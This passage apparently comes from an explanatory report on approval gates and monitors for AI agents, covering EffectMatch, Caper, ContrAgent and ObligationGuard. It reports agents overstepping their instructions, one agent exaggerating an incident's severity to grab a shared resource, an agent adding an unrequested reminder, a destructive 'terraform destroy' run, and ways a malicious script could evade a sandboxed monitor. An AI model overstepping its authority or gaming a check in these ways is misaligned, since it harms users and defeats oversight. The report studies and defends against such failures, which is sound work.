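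Feng and colleagues then tested whether guard models, which check an agent's behaviour for safety problems, can find such gaps. Their benchmark, ObligationBench, has 240 records of agents doing software tasks. Half contain at least one unfulfilled obligation (2.83 on average), and the other half contain none. Among 14 existing models, the best found 48.97% of the missing actions. No model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10.00% of the records with unfulfilled obligations. Three models built specifically as guards each found at most 5.60% of the missing actions.

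Training helped. ObligationGuard, a small model that Feng and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic examples, reached 57.52% recall and gave the exact list in 21.67% of cases. A larger version reached 62.54% and 25.83%.

ObligationGuard was also tested on a working agent, where it listed what was still missing when the agent first tried to finish a task. The share of tasks with code that both worked and was secure rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, and the share with working code barely changed. A general reminder to recheck for safety issues raised the share with working, secure code only to 8.1%, so naming the missing step seems to matter.

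These results come only from software tasks, and the ratio could differ for payments or emails. They also depend heavily on GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the failures, drafted the benchmark's labels, wrote the training examples and judged the models' answers. Two software engineers corrected the benchmark's labels, but Feng and colleagues describe no such review of the labels behind the 56.92% and 30.00% figures. The distinction between omissions and forbidden actions is also unclear, since a missing expiry check could count as an unfulfilled obligation or as writing insecure code, which is a forbidden action. The study is good evidence that omissions are common in coding, but weaker evidence that they are almost twice as common as forbidden actions.

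### Stating the duty first

An agent leaves countless things undone at any moment. On Monday it also didn't test the smoke alarms or renegotiate the rent. If all of these counted as omissions, every agent would always be at fault, and no designer could finish checking for them.

This objection is right about omissions in general, so a check has to use duties that someone stated beforehand. They can come from the user's instruction, an organization's rules or something the agent did earlier, such as creating a temporary file. Each listed duty should specify the triggering event, the action, the deadline and the evidence that will count as completion. For example, "Cancel the annual plan before Friday, and keep the provider's confirmation" is specific enough to check, while "Look after the subscriptions" is too vague.

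Even experts disagree about duties that nobody has written down. The two engineers who reviewed ObligationBench had the full record of each run, but before discussion they agreed on the complete set of missing actions in only 82.2% of cases. Stating duties first also improved the training data. The trained model's recall was 57.52% when Feng and colleagues fixed the duties before generating each example, compared with 45.43% when they generated everything together.

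The list of duties will be incomplete, and any harm from neglecting an unlisted duty remains residual harm. A designer can reduce this harm with a broader duty that still has clear limits, such as "Report any charge above 50 dollars due this week that appears in an account you open for this task." In the earlier example, this duty would have required the agent to report the renewal that moved to Wednesday. A duty to "warn about anything important" would cover more, but a model would have to judge what is important, and it would miss some things and raise false alarms about others. ObligationGuard reported missing actions in about 11% of the runs that had none.

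### Keeping track of the list

Once the list exists, software can check whether the agent follows it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor for rules such as "the agent must send a confirmation after each refund." If the rule sets no deadline, the duty stays pending until the agent sends the confirmation. When the session ends, ContrAgent prompts the agent to carry out whatever is still pending, and records a failure if the agent doesn't.

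When a rule requires a particular next action, ContrAgent can reject every other action until the agent takes it. A gate could similarly stop an agent from marking a task as finished while it has unmet obligations. These checks enforce only part of a duty, because the agent can still stop working. In a test on healthcare procedures, an agent monitored by ContrAgent completed 83% of the permitted tasks, compared with 90% without the monitor. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent received the message about a blocked action and could have tried again, but didn't.

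Showing the agent the list may not be enough. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested agents on projects with many steps, some of which the user cancelled or changed. One large model, working without extra reasoning, completed 38% of the projects without error when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an instruction at each turn about the status of the requested step raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused wrong actions raised it to 98%. The gate couldn't force the right action, so the agent could still omit steps.

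The user in that test asked for each step in turn, so the agent never had to notice a duty unprompted. Another benchmark required the agent to recognize from ordinary text when it was time to act. There, showing the agent the record worked at least as well as the gates, because the software that determined what was due also made mistakes. Direct instructions therefore work better for duties with a clear trigger, such as a date, than for duties that depend on interpreting a situation.

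Recording each obligation as soon as it arises also helps. In Feng and colleagues' tests of five models, average recall fell from 42.82% when at most four actions followed the first obligation to 25.48% when more than sixteen did.

### Deadlines and default actions

To avoid harm from a late answer, the protocol needs a rule for what happens when the user doesn't reply. The seven-day limit in Cloudflare's sample code may suit a payment that can wait, but it is too long for the subscription task, which the user gave on Monday for a plan that renews on Friday.

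The designer can work backwards from the deadline. Suppose the plan renews at midnight as Friday begins. The user gets 24 hours to answer, then a second member of the household gets 12, and the cancellation takes up to two hours. The agent must therefore propose the cancellation at least 38 hours ahead, by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If it hasn't done so by then, the gate can alert the user while there is still time to cancel.

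The designer also has to choose a default action for when nobody answers. Silence isn't approval, so if the default is to act, the user has to approve that in advance. The quote might read "If nobody has answered by 10 p.m. on Thursday, cancel the annual plan." The gate can then cancel the plan with a valid approval, if it has the login.

The drawback is that nobody judges whether the action still makes sense when it runs. The fee may have risen since Monday, or the user may be in hospital and unable to object. An agent acting on an attacker's instructions could also time its requests for when the user is asleep. So only the approver should be able to set a default, and the gate should recheck facts such as the fee before the action runs. A default to act makes most sense when the action is easier to undo than the omission. If the user can restart the annual plan at any time but can't get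 the 240 dollars back, cancelling is the better default. For the storage plan with the shared photos, keeping it is better.

Some actions, such as an emergency stop on a laboratory instrument, are too urgent to wait for any answer.

### Cleanup approved in advance

Some of an agent's obligations arise from its own earlier actions. In one of Feng and colleagues' training scenarios, an agent has to restore missing invoices from an encrypted backup. It decrypts the backup into a temporary file and must delete the file afterwards, because a later job on the same machine could read the customers' financial details in it. If the deletion needs its own approval, the agent may never propose it, or the user may answer too late.

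The gate can instead ask the user to approve both actions together, for example "Decrypt the backup into a temporary file, and delete that file when the restore ends or after two hours." After approval, the gate stores the deletion and runs it on time, even if the agent has crashed. The gate can do this because it has the file's location and permission to delete it.

This makes the quote longer, and the cleanup can do damage if circumstances change. For example, if the restore takes three hours, the gate deletes the file while the agent still needs it. Many actions can't be cleaned up, such as sending an email that someone has already read. For payments, a contract that must end in settlement or refund serves a similar purpose.

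Changing the order of the steps can also make an interruption less harmful. If the agent orders the new phone plan before it cancels the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves the family with two plans instead of none. They may pay twice for a few days, but their phones will still work.

### A report of what was not done

The software should also compare the list of obligations with the gate's records and the providers' confirmations, and report to the user which ones are still open. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, because an agent that overlooked the annual plan will probably leave it out of the summary too.

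The report has to arrive while the user can still act. If it arrives on Saturday instead of Wednesday, it can explain the charge but is too late to prevent the renewal. The report also gives the user more to read, and a designer can't assume that anyone reads it carefully, because perfect approval covers only quotes. One solution is to turn each open item into a question the user has to answer, such as "Cancel the annual plan, or let it renew for 240 dollars?"

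### The 240-dollar renewal

The user's instruction already gave the agent a duty and a deadline but didn't name the twelve subscriptions, so the agent must first list them. It should work from card statements rather than memory, and search back at least twelve months because an annual plan may appear only once a year.

On Monday the user checks the list and sets a default for each subscription. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday the gate finds no proposal for the annual plan. It prompts the agent and sends the user its own quote of the cancellation fee and the $240 renewal. If nobody answers by 10 p.m. on Thursday, the gate rechecks the fee and applies the default.

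If the default is to cancel, the plan ends before Friday unless someone in the household chooses to keep it. This assumes that the plan is on the list, the fee hasn't changed, the gate has the login, and the provider completes the cancellation within two hours. Without the login, the gate can only warn the user on Wednesday and leave the cancellation to them. And if the search of the card statements missed a thirteenth subscription, such as one paid for through an app store, it will renew without warning.

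## Checking for effects that the approval request leaves out

In the subscription example, the user approved "Cancel the storage plan", and the gate ran exactly that action. The provider then deleted the shared photos, because it deletes a plan's files when the plan ends. Neither binding nor perfect approval prevented this, because the quote left out the photos.

### Where the extra effects come from

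Software often does more than the person using it asked for, usually because somebody set it up that way long before.

- A database can contain triggers, rules that run extra commands whenever certain data change. The agent updates one row, and a trigger writes another row in a different table.
- Deletions can cascade. If a shop's database links orders to customers, deleting a customer may also delete that customer's orders.
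- Other people's systems react. When an agent cancels a meeting, the calendar service emails everyone invited, and a guest's own agent may then cancel a train ticket.
- Some effects come later. A command can edit a script that runs the next time the computer starts, so nothing looks wrong until then.

Shell commands, the typed commands that coding agents use to operate a computer, are especially hard to judge from a quote in an approval request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes old build files and then rebuilds a program. What it removes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The approver sees the same command whether it will delete only files that the build can recreate or delete the source code and the project's history.

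Reading an approval request more carefully can't reveal effects that it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases in which everything visible before execution was identical, but one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. An approver who sees only that information has to give both cases the same answer, so one who lets x of the clean cases through can stop at most 38 − x of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, let 8 clean cases through and stopped 30 with hidden effects, the most it could have stopped after approving those 8. A check of the effects themselves got all 38 pairs right.

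### Comparing the outcome with the approval

Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, compares the changes an action made with the changes someone approved. This comparison requires a precise definition of each.

The approved outcome, A, is the collection of lasting changes that the approver accepts for one execution. It is a finite multiset, meaning that order doesn't matter but repeats count, so sending two identical notifications differs from sending one. An effect profile, p, sets in advance how much detail is recorded about each change. A coarse profile records only which tables the action writes to, which operations it uses on them and how often. A finer one also records which item changes and its new value. Under the coarse profile, two imports of 200 customers look the same even if one gets a customer's name wrong.

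The observation boundary, ∂p, covers the data that the profile can observe and the routes by which changes can spread. Before an action runs, EffectMatch checks every route through which the action could save or send something. If any route is neither observed nor blocked, EffectMatch does not run the action.

The actual outcome, E, contains the changes inside the boundary that the evidence attributes to this execution, in the same form as A. E is complete if it includes every change the action made within the boundary, at the profile's level of detail. There are three possible verdicts:

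- exact, if E is complete and E = A;
- diverged, if E is complete and E ≠ A;
- indeterminate, if EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete.

An outcome can be indeterminate even when every record matches A, because a record may be missing. An outcome can also diverge because an approved change didn't happen.

The definitions help only if A and E come from separate sources. The user or the application supplies A, and the database supplies the evidence for E. If the agent wrote either one, the check would depend on the agent's own account of its work.

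### Invoice 4711

In the earlier invoice example, someone approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The approved outcome has one element:

A = {{invoice[4711].status: pending → paid}}

The company's database also has a trigger that adds a notification whenever an invoice changes. Nobody mentioned the notification in the approval. EffectMatch handles the update as follows.

1. It checks that the boundary covers the invoice table, the notification table and the trigger that connects them.
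2. It runs the command inside a transaction, a group of database changes that the system can still cancel together, and keeps the transaction open. The command reports success.
3. It forces any postponed triggers to run immediately, so that their changes become visible too.
4. It reads the audit records, which list two changes:

   E = A ⊎ {{insert notification(4711)}}

The symbol ⊎ adds one multiset to another.
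5. E is complete and differs from A, so the verdict is diverged. EffectMatch cancels the transaction, which leaves the invoice pending and the notification table empty.
6. EffectMatch saves the rejection, so a later program, such as one that reconciles the accounts, finds the record and doesn't continue as if the invoice were paid.

A simpler safeguard would reread the invoice after the update. It would find the status "paid" and miss the notification.

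EffectMatch detects only that nobody approved the notification, not whether it does any harm. Most companies would probably welcome the notification. If the company wants it, someone has to add it to A and approve the update again. This is tedious the first time, but afterwards the quote includes an effect it used to leave out.

### How well the comparison works

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. They worked out each approved outcome by hand before the run. In one task, a customer has received a phone but not its case, and wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled. The approved outcome cancels the case, refunds 35 to the original payment methods and leaves everything else unchanged, details that an instruction to "cancel the order" would not specify.

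The researchers then introduced faults by leaving out a change, repeating one, altering a value (a refund of 36, for instance) or changing an unrelated field such as the account's email address. Thirty-nine combinations of task and fault produced a wrong result, and the researchers ran each one three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 of these runs and accepted all 36 runs without faults. A simpler safeguard, which discards changes only when a tool reports an error, accepted all 117 wrong results.

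A larger test used 206 public tasks, again with three runs of each version. EffectMatch accepted all 618 clean runs and saved no wrong results. Without it, 354 of the 618 runs with a missing change and 138 of the 618 with a repeated change saved a wrong result. However, the approved outcome, A, was the saved result of an earlier clean run. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can enforce an approved outcome it is given, but doesn't show how anyone would write that outcome.

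The larger test also included no hidden extra effects, the subject of this section. The clearest evidence on them comes from three database tasks. A rule that read the submitted commands caught all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the text. When a database trigger made the extra change instead, the rule missed all nine and EffectMatch stopped them all. In another set of tests, an agent created a reminder that nobody had requested, and every run still passed the benchmark's check that the task was complete, so checking for task completion can miss unrequested effects.

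Writing the approved outcomes takes work. The public database benchmark had 21 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues implemented three. Of the other 18, ten needed further support for their setup or business rules, and five asked the agent to create functions, triggers or access policies, which the system didn't yet handle. The researchers wrote all the approved outcomes themselves, so the tests don't show whether an ordinary user could read one and notice a mistake.

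### What the boundary excludes

An exact verdict applies only within the boundary. In the database tests, the boundary covered 11 to 13 tables, including some that the task had no reason to change. It excluded some leftover state, such as counters that a database doesn't reset when it cancels a transaction. EffectMatch also relies on administrators to keep certain permissions and functions unchanged while an action runs, although it checks the configuration again just before making the action's changes permanent.

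A check covers much less when someone else owns the service. On GitHub, EffectMatch reread only an issue's title, text, status, labels and assigned people. It could detect that a title was wrong, but not whether the agent's request or another person had changed it. It could not detect any emails that GitHub might send about the issue.

None of the boundaries used in the tests included what people do after a change. For example, a supplier may see invoice 4711 marked as paid and ship the goods. If the payment never arrived, the supplier loses money because of a change that EffectMatch would classify as exact.

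### Running the command before approving it

EffectMatch needs the approved outcome before the action runs. In October 2026 Wu and colleagues presented Caper, which runs a coding agent's command first and then gives the approver a report of what happened.

Each task runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, disconnects it from the network, runs the command and records what it does. The agent doesn't see the output yet. Caper then summarizes the recording in an effects report that lists changed files, the command's output, attempts to connect to the network, and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it also shows which lines changed. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

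The approver in Caper is a language model, but a person could read the same report. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw recording, which is too long for anyone to read before every command.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent would cause harm such as leaking a password. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 19.7% without any approval, and 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems.

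Each of those 102 tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The comparison with these safe versions is the most useful one, because an approver can always reduce harm by refusing more often.

| What the approver saw | Harm in dangerous tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
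| The same, with effects observed in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than showing it observed effects, but the approver still blocked most of the safe commands. With observed effects, it could tell safe commands from harmful ones.

The second set of tasks suits Caper because all the damage is to files inside the container, where the recording can detect it. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's automatic judge, which had flagged some harmless runs. With the original judge, Caper's harm rate was 9.0%, still the lowest. Neither test included an attacker who knew about Caper. A malicious script might detect the container and do nothing harmful there, delay the damage, or spread it over several commands that each look harmless.

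### Choosing a method for each action

A designer has four main options, and the right one depends on how many of the action's effects the gate can hold back and observe.

| Method | How it works | What the designer can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and inspect | The action runs, but its changes stay provisional until they pass the check | No unapproved change inside the boundary becomes permanent |
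| Simulate | The action runs on a copy, or a model predicts its effects, and the real action runs after approval | The approver saw the effects of a similar run |
| Check afterwards | The action runs for real, and the gate then reads the result | A mismatch that the gate detects stops the steps that depend on it |
| Refuse | The gate blocks actions whose effects it can't observe | The agent doesn't cause those effects |

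Staging gives the strongest guarantee and works for database changes, files in a container and services that let the gate save a draft. The designer still has to choose whether the person approves before or after the trial run. If approval comes after, as in Caper, nobody has to predict the effects, but the changes must stay provisional while the person decides. EffectMatch locks the tables it is checking until it accepts or cancels the changes. That is fine for a few milliseconds, but if a manager took hours to answer, nobody else could update the invoices until then. Shared databases are therefore better suited to approval in advance, while approval after a trial run works for private copies, where waiting doesn't block other users.

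A simulation avoids the locks, but the real run may differ from it because the data may change in between or the script may depend on the time of day. Caper avoids this by keeping the trial run's result, so an allowed command runs only once. A designer who uses a separate copy should run the real action through a second check, or tell the approver that the effects are an estimate.

Refusing is the gate's safest option, but it often annoys the user, who then has to do the job by hand. It makes most sense when the action is rare and its unseen effects could be serious.

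### Why a sent payment gets a weaker promise

A gate can't stage a bank transfer the way it stages a database update, because the bank doesn't let outsiders pause its internal changes and inspect them. EffectMatch distinguishes two such cases.

An approval gate works better when it controls the only route to the payment service. It then writes the payment request itself from the approved outcome, so the agent can't add a field, and attaches an identifier that stops a retry from paying twice. A gate that lacks some of that control can only restrict the requests that pass through it. Either way, the gate receives information about what the bank did only after the request has gone out. The transfer might incur a currency fee or overdraw the account, and the gate may never receive a record of it.

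For a staged change, the designer can promise that an unapproved effect inside the boundary won't become permanent. The designer of a payment system can promise that the gate sends only the approved request and that later steps wait if the result is wrong or unclear, but by then the money has already moved. A refund is a new action that needs its own approval, and it may not reverse an overdraft charge.

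The tests of Caper included YoloFS, a system from the earlier study of agents that work on people's files. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes and lets it undo them. On the 102 tasks with hidden damage, 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no approval, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

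### Deciding which effects are material

Even a designer who could observe every effect of an action would have to leave most of them out of the approval request. Cancelling a storage plan changes the provider's billing records, its backups and its revenue for the month. A cousin might then be unable to find a wedding photo and ask around, and someone else might spend an evening searching an old laptop for it. Each consequence has further consequences, so even a perfect approver could never finish reading a complete list.

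*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) connects the problem of defining side effects to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action does not change. The paper concludes that developing an extensive definition of side effects is "difficult at best". Someone therefore has to decide which effects are material, meaning important enough that the approval request must include them.

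Designers make this decision even when they don't notice it. EffectMatch's designers make it when they choose the tables and profile, and Caper's make it when they set the rules for condensing the recording. When Wu and colleagues made one small change to those rules, removing the changed lines from the effects report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The entire increase came from overwritten files, which the report now showed only as files whose size had changed.

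A workable rule is that the quote includes every effect of the protected kinds, however small, and anything nobody can restore. It should also name what the gate didn't check, for example "Effects on other people who use this account: not checked." Otherwise the user can't tell whether there are no other effects or nobody looked for them. A careful user who sees that line can refuse because too much is unknown.

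Two lines of research offer more systematic ways to decide, one by asking the user and the other by measuring how much an action disrupts its surroundings.

### Asking the user which side effects are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as the state of a door or a carpet. The user has told the agent that some features are free to change and others are locked. The agent doesn't know whether it may change the rest, and it treats them as locked until the user allows a change.

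In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across the room. The quickest path dirties a carpet. On every other path, the robot has to open a door and either move one of two boxes, which may contain something fragile, or walk around them. Asking the user about every feature would be "unbearably tedious", so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door, because no best plan would touch them whatever the user allowed.

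If the robot may ask only once, about k features, it chooses the question with the smallest possible regret. Let Φq be the features it asks about and Φc the ones that the user would in fact allow it to change. Let u(Φq, Φc) be the value of the best safe plan once the robot has the answer. The maximum regret of a question is

MR(Φq) = max [u(Φq′, Φc) − u(Φq, Φc)],

where the maximum covers every other question Φq′ of the same size and every possible Φc. In words, it is the most the robot could lose by asking this question instead of a better one. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the researchers' algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search wherever they compared the two, with less computation.

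This version assumes that the robot already knows at least one safe plan. A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops that assumption and has the robot find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible.

Both the relevance test and the choice of question depend on the robot having a complete list of features and a correct model of what each action changes, so that it is uncertain only about what the user wants. An agent would ask about the photos if its model included "cancelling the storage plan deletes the shared photos", but would have no reason to ask if its list of features covered only the plan's status and price. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses the harder case where the agent doesn't know about the side effect. It proposes that the agent learn from the user's feedback,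 or that someone change the agent's surroundings to make the side effect less damaging.

### Penalising side effects

The second approach avoids a list of features. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, train an agent with a reward for its task minus a penalty for its impact on the environment:

r(s, a) − β · d(s_new; s_base)

Here r is the task reward for action a in state s, and d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state. The number β sets how much that difference counts. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but walk around a vase when it easily can.

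Their measure of difference, relative reachability, asks how many states of the world the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach as easily now. If R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s, and there are |S| states in total, then

d(s_new; s_base) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s_base; s) − R(s_new; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all states s. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one. A penalty that only asked whether the agent could return to the baseline would treat both the same.

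The baseline is harder to choose, and the researchers show how each candidate can produce odd behaviour.

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one simulation it takes a dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, it may undo its own success. It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without it.
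- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, it can miss delayed effects. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it.

The two papers recommend different remedies. The 2018 paper favours the latest-action baseline, with added predictions of delayed effects. The 2020 paper found that these predictions still miss cases like the door, and recommends comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The 2020 paper also replaces the count of reachable states with the agent's ability to carry out possible future tasks, but takes the baseline as given.

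Both papers tested their methods in small grid worlds, and the 2018 experiments used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a related penalty in much larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and the agent avoided many side effects while completing its task. A household's online accounts are even less like the small grid worlds, and nobody has a perfect model of those accounts.

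The penalty doesn't remove the need to decide which effects are material either. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so losing a temporary file could count as much as losing the only copy of a photo. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would again depend on the user's judgement.

These methods shape how an agent acts and don't write quotes, but a quote also needs a baseline. "This action deletes 3,400 photos" implies a comparison with leaving the plan alone, which would keep the photos. The same comparison leaves out the 240-dollar renewal, because the renewal happens if the agent does nothing. The designer still needs the separate obligations check to catch it.

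### The deleted photos

The gate can't stage the cancellation because it doesn't control the storage provider's system. Checking afterwards may fail too. If the provider keeps files for 30 days after a plan ends, a check an hour after the cancellation will find every photo still in the account.

The gate therefore has to collect its information before the user decides. With read-only access to the account, it can count the files and see who shares them. It can also look up what the provider does with files when a plan ends. A better quote would then read:

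"This would cancel the storage plan. The account holds 3,400 photos, which four other people can see. The provider deletes all files 30 days after cancellation. I have not checked whether copies exist elsewhere."

A user who wants to keep the photos will reject this. The gate should write the quote from the account's data, not from the agent's description. The sentence about the 30 days needs more care because it comes from the provider's terms, which can change and which a model may misread. A designer can have a person check that sentence once for each common provider.

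The household can also make the deletion less harmful by having the agent copy the photos to a disk first. The gate checks the number of copied files and their hashes against the originals before it asks about the cancellation. The copies won't include comments, album titles or the links that relatives use to open the photos, so the quote has to list those as losses.

If the gate can't read an account's contents, it should refuse to cancel the plan and tell the user early enough to cancel it by hand before Friday. The designer can then promise that the gate never cancels a storage plan unless the quote includes the number of files and the provider's stated deletion date. Anyone can check that promise against the gate's records. A promise that no photo will ever be lost would also depend on the provider following its own terms.

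## Checking that the user and the agent mean the same thing

In the subscription example, the user approved "Cancel the music plan" and lost the family plan. The household has two music plans, and the user and the agent had different ones in mind. The checks described so far would not have caught this, because the gate ran exactly the action it had quoted, and the quote was true, since a music plan did end.

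### Three kinds of misunderstanding

Suppose both plans are in the user's name, nobody has played anything on the user's own plan for months, and the children use the family plan every day. The user could then approve the wrong thing in at least three ways.

- The same words refer to different things, as "the music plan" did.
- The request leaves a question open. The user asked the agent to cancel "unused" subscriptions but didn't specify unused by whom. The agent checks only the user's listening history, and by that measure both plans are idle.
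- The action fits the request but defeats its purpose. The agent proposes to cancel the right plan, for a fee of 15 dollars. That plan costs 5 dollars a month and would end by itself in two months, so cancelling it costs more than it saves. The user, who wanted to save money, assumes that it helps.

A more precise name would settle which plan the agent means. It wouldn't settle what counts as unused, or whether cancelling saves any money.

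Confusion about what a word covers can destroy a business's records. Fortune (2026) reported that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a new website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify which systems were live and which were safe to delete. The agent ran "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything listed in a written description of a computer system. Grigorev wanted to delete duplicates, but according to Tom's Hardware the description also covered his existing course website. The command wiped both sites, including a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots he relied on as backups. Amazon restored the data within about a day. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds that Grigorev had approved the command and doesn't blame the agent for running it.

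An action can stay within an agent's assignment and still defeat the purpose of the work. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) simulated two agents that each had to resolve one security incident before a deadline. They shared one slot for urgent help, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. Two tested defences blocked every attempt by an agent to touch the other's incident, and avoidable missed deadlines fell from 15 and 14 in 40 runs to at most 1. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Neither defence detected this, because the agent was supposed to edit that record. A supervisor asked to approve "Raise incident A to critical" could easily miss the exaggeration too.

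### Why a truthful quote and a careful reader are not enough

A careful reader compares the quote with what they want. The user wants the music plan cancelled, and the quote describes cancelling the music plan, so the two match however many times the user rereads the quote. Nothing in the quote indicates that it could mean something else.

People face the same problem when they talk to each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term grounding for how people deal with it. One person presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The exchange is complete only when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan argue that the absence of complaints is weak evidence of understanding, so people look for positive signs.

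Some replies show more clearly than others whether the listener has understood. In a Marx Brothers example, Groucho tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico reveals his misunderstanding by asking where he should meet him. If Chico had said "all right", Groucho would not have discovered the misunderstanding, because that answer fits both readings.

Users click "Approve" whether or not they have understood the agent, so the click doesn't show whether they have. A better approval request asks for a response that would differ depending on how the user understood the agent. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists a related weakness among the known problems of AI systems, namely shallow exchanges that give neither side recognizable evidence of a shared understanding.

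How much evidence people need that they have understood each other depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan cite a study of calls to British directory enquiries, in which customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. A wrong digit would have made the number useless. By the same reasoning, an agent should ask a more demanding question before deleting something than before changing a font.

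### Instructions as incomplete contracts

A more complete instruction from the user rarely prevents all this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing the goals people give AI systems with contracts. Even a simple agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for 200 dollars leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

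Economists explain such gaps in several ways. People can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes effort. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. People may also deliberately leave a term open to settle later, when they expect to know more.

Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

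A fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" can't replace this understanding. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case the vase wouldn't matter. Or the vase might be sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms around them, as people do.

A confirmation protocol also lets the user give a short instruction and settle its open terms later, when the quotes arrive. This works only if the quote presents the open term as a question. If the agent quotes only "Cancel the music plan," it has decided what "unused" in the instruction means without telling the user that the term was open.

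### How often agents guess

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what agents do with incomplete requests. They took 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches of code, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how exactly they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, but the correct action stayed the same. The agents ran without confirmation, so the results show roughly what a gate would have to catch.

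How precisely the request named the target mattered most. When it named the exact target, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets. Making the intended action vaguer had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have reached shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).

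Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but they didn't consistently ask more as the intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easier to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a vague intent gives it nothing so concrete to ask. Some of the models were small, and stronger ones may guess less.

The 19.2% figure given earlier comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill. The study covers a wider range of work, including travel, finance and healthcare. Its tasks were based on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each one, the researchers specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing the task, and which actions the user had not authorized.

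In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient procedure (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%). This matters because security research often leaves out honest misunderstandings. For example, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which an agent's actions reflect what the user intended, but it considers only failures caused by attacks.

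Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the type of work. It doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement, since agents may ask more on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. A language model played the user. It had a fixed intention, always replied and had instructions to refuse every unauthorized action, whereas real users change their minds and misread questions.

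A person can see everything an AI agent did and still be unsure whether it stayed within the request. In one task, a performer asked the AI agent to send their show dates to a booking agent. It sent the dates along with the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. A human judge considered the additions unauthorized, while an AI judge considered them harmless context. Although the judges agreed on what had been sent, they disagreed about what "show dates" included.

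### What asking is worth

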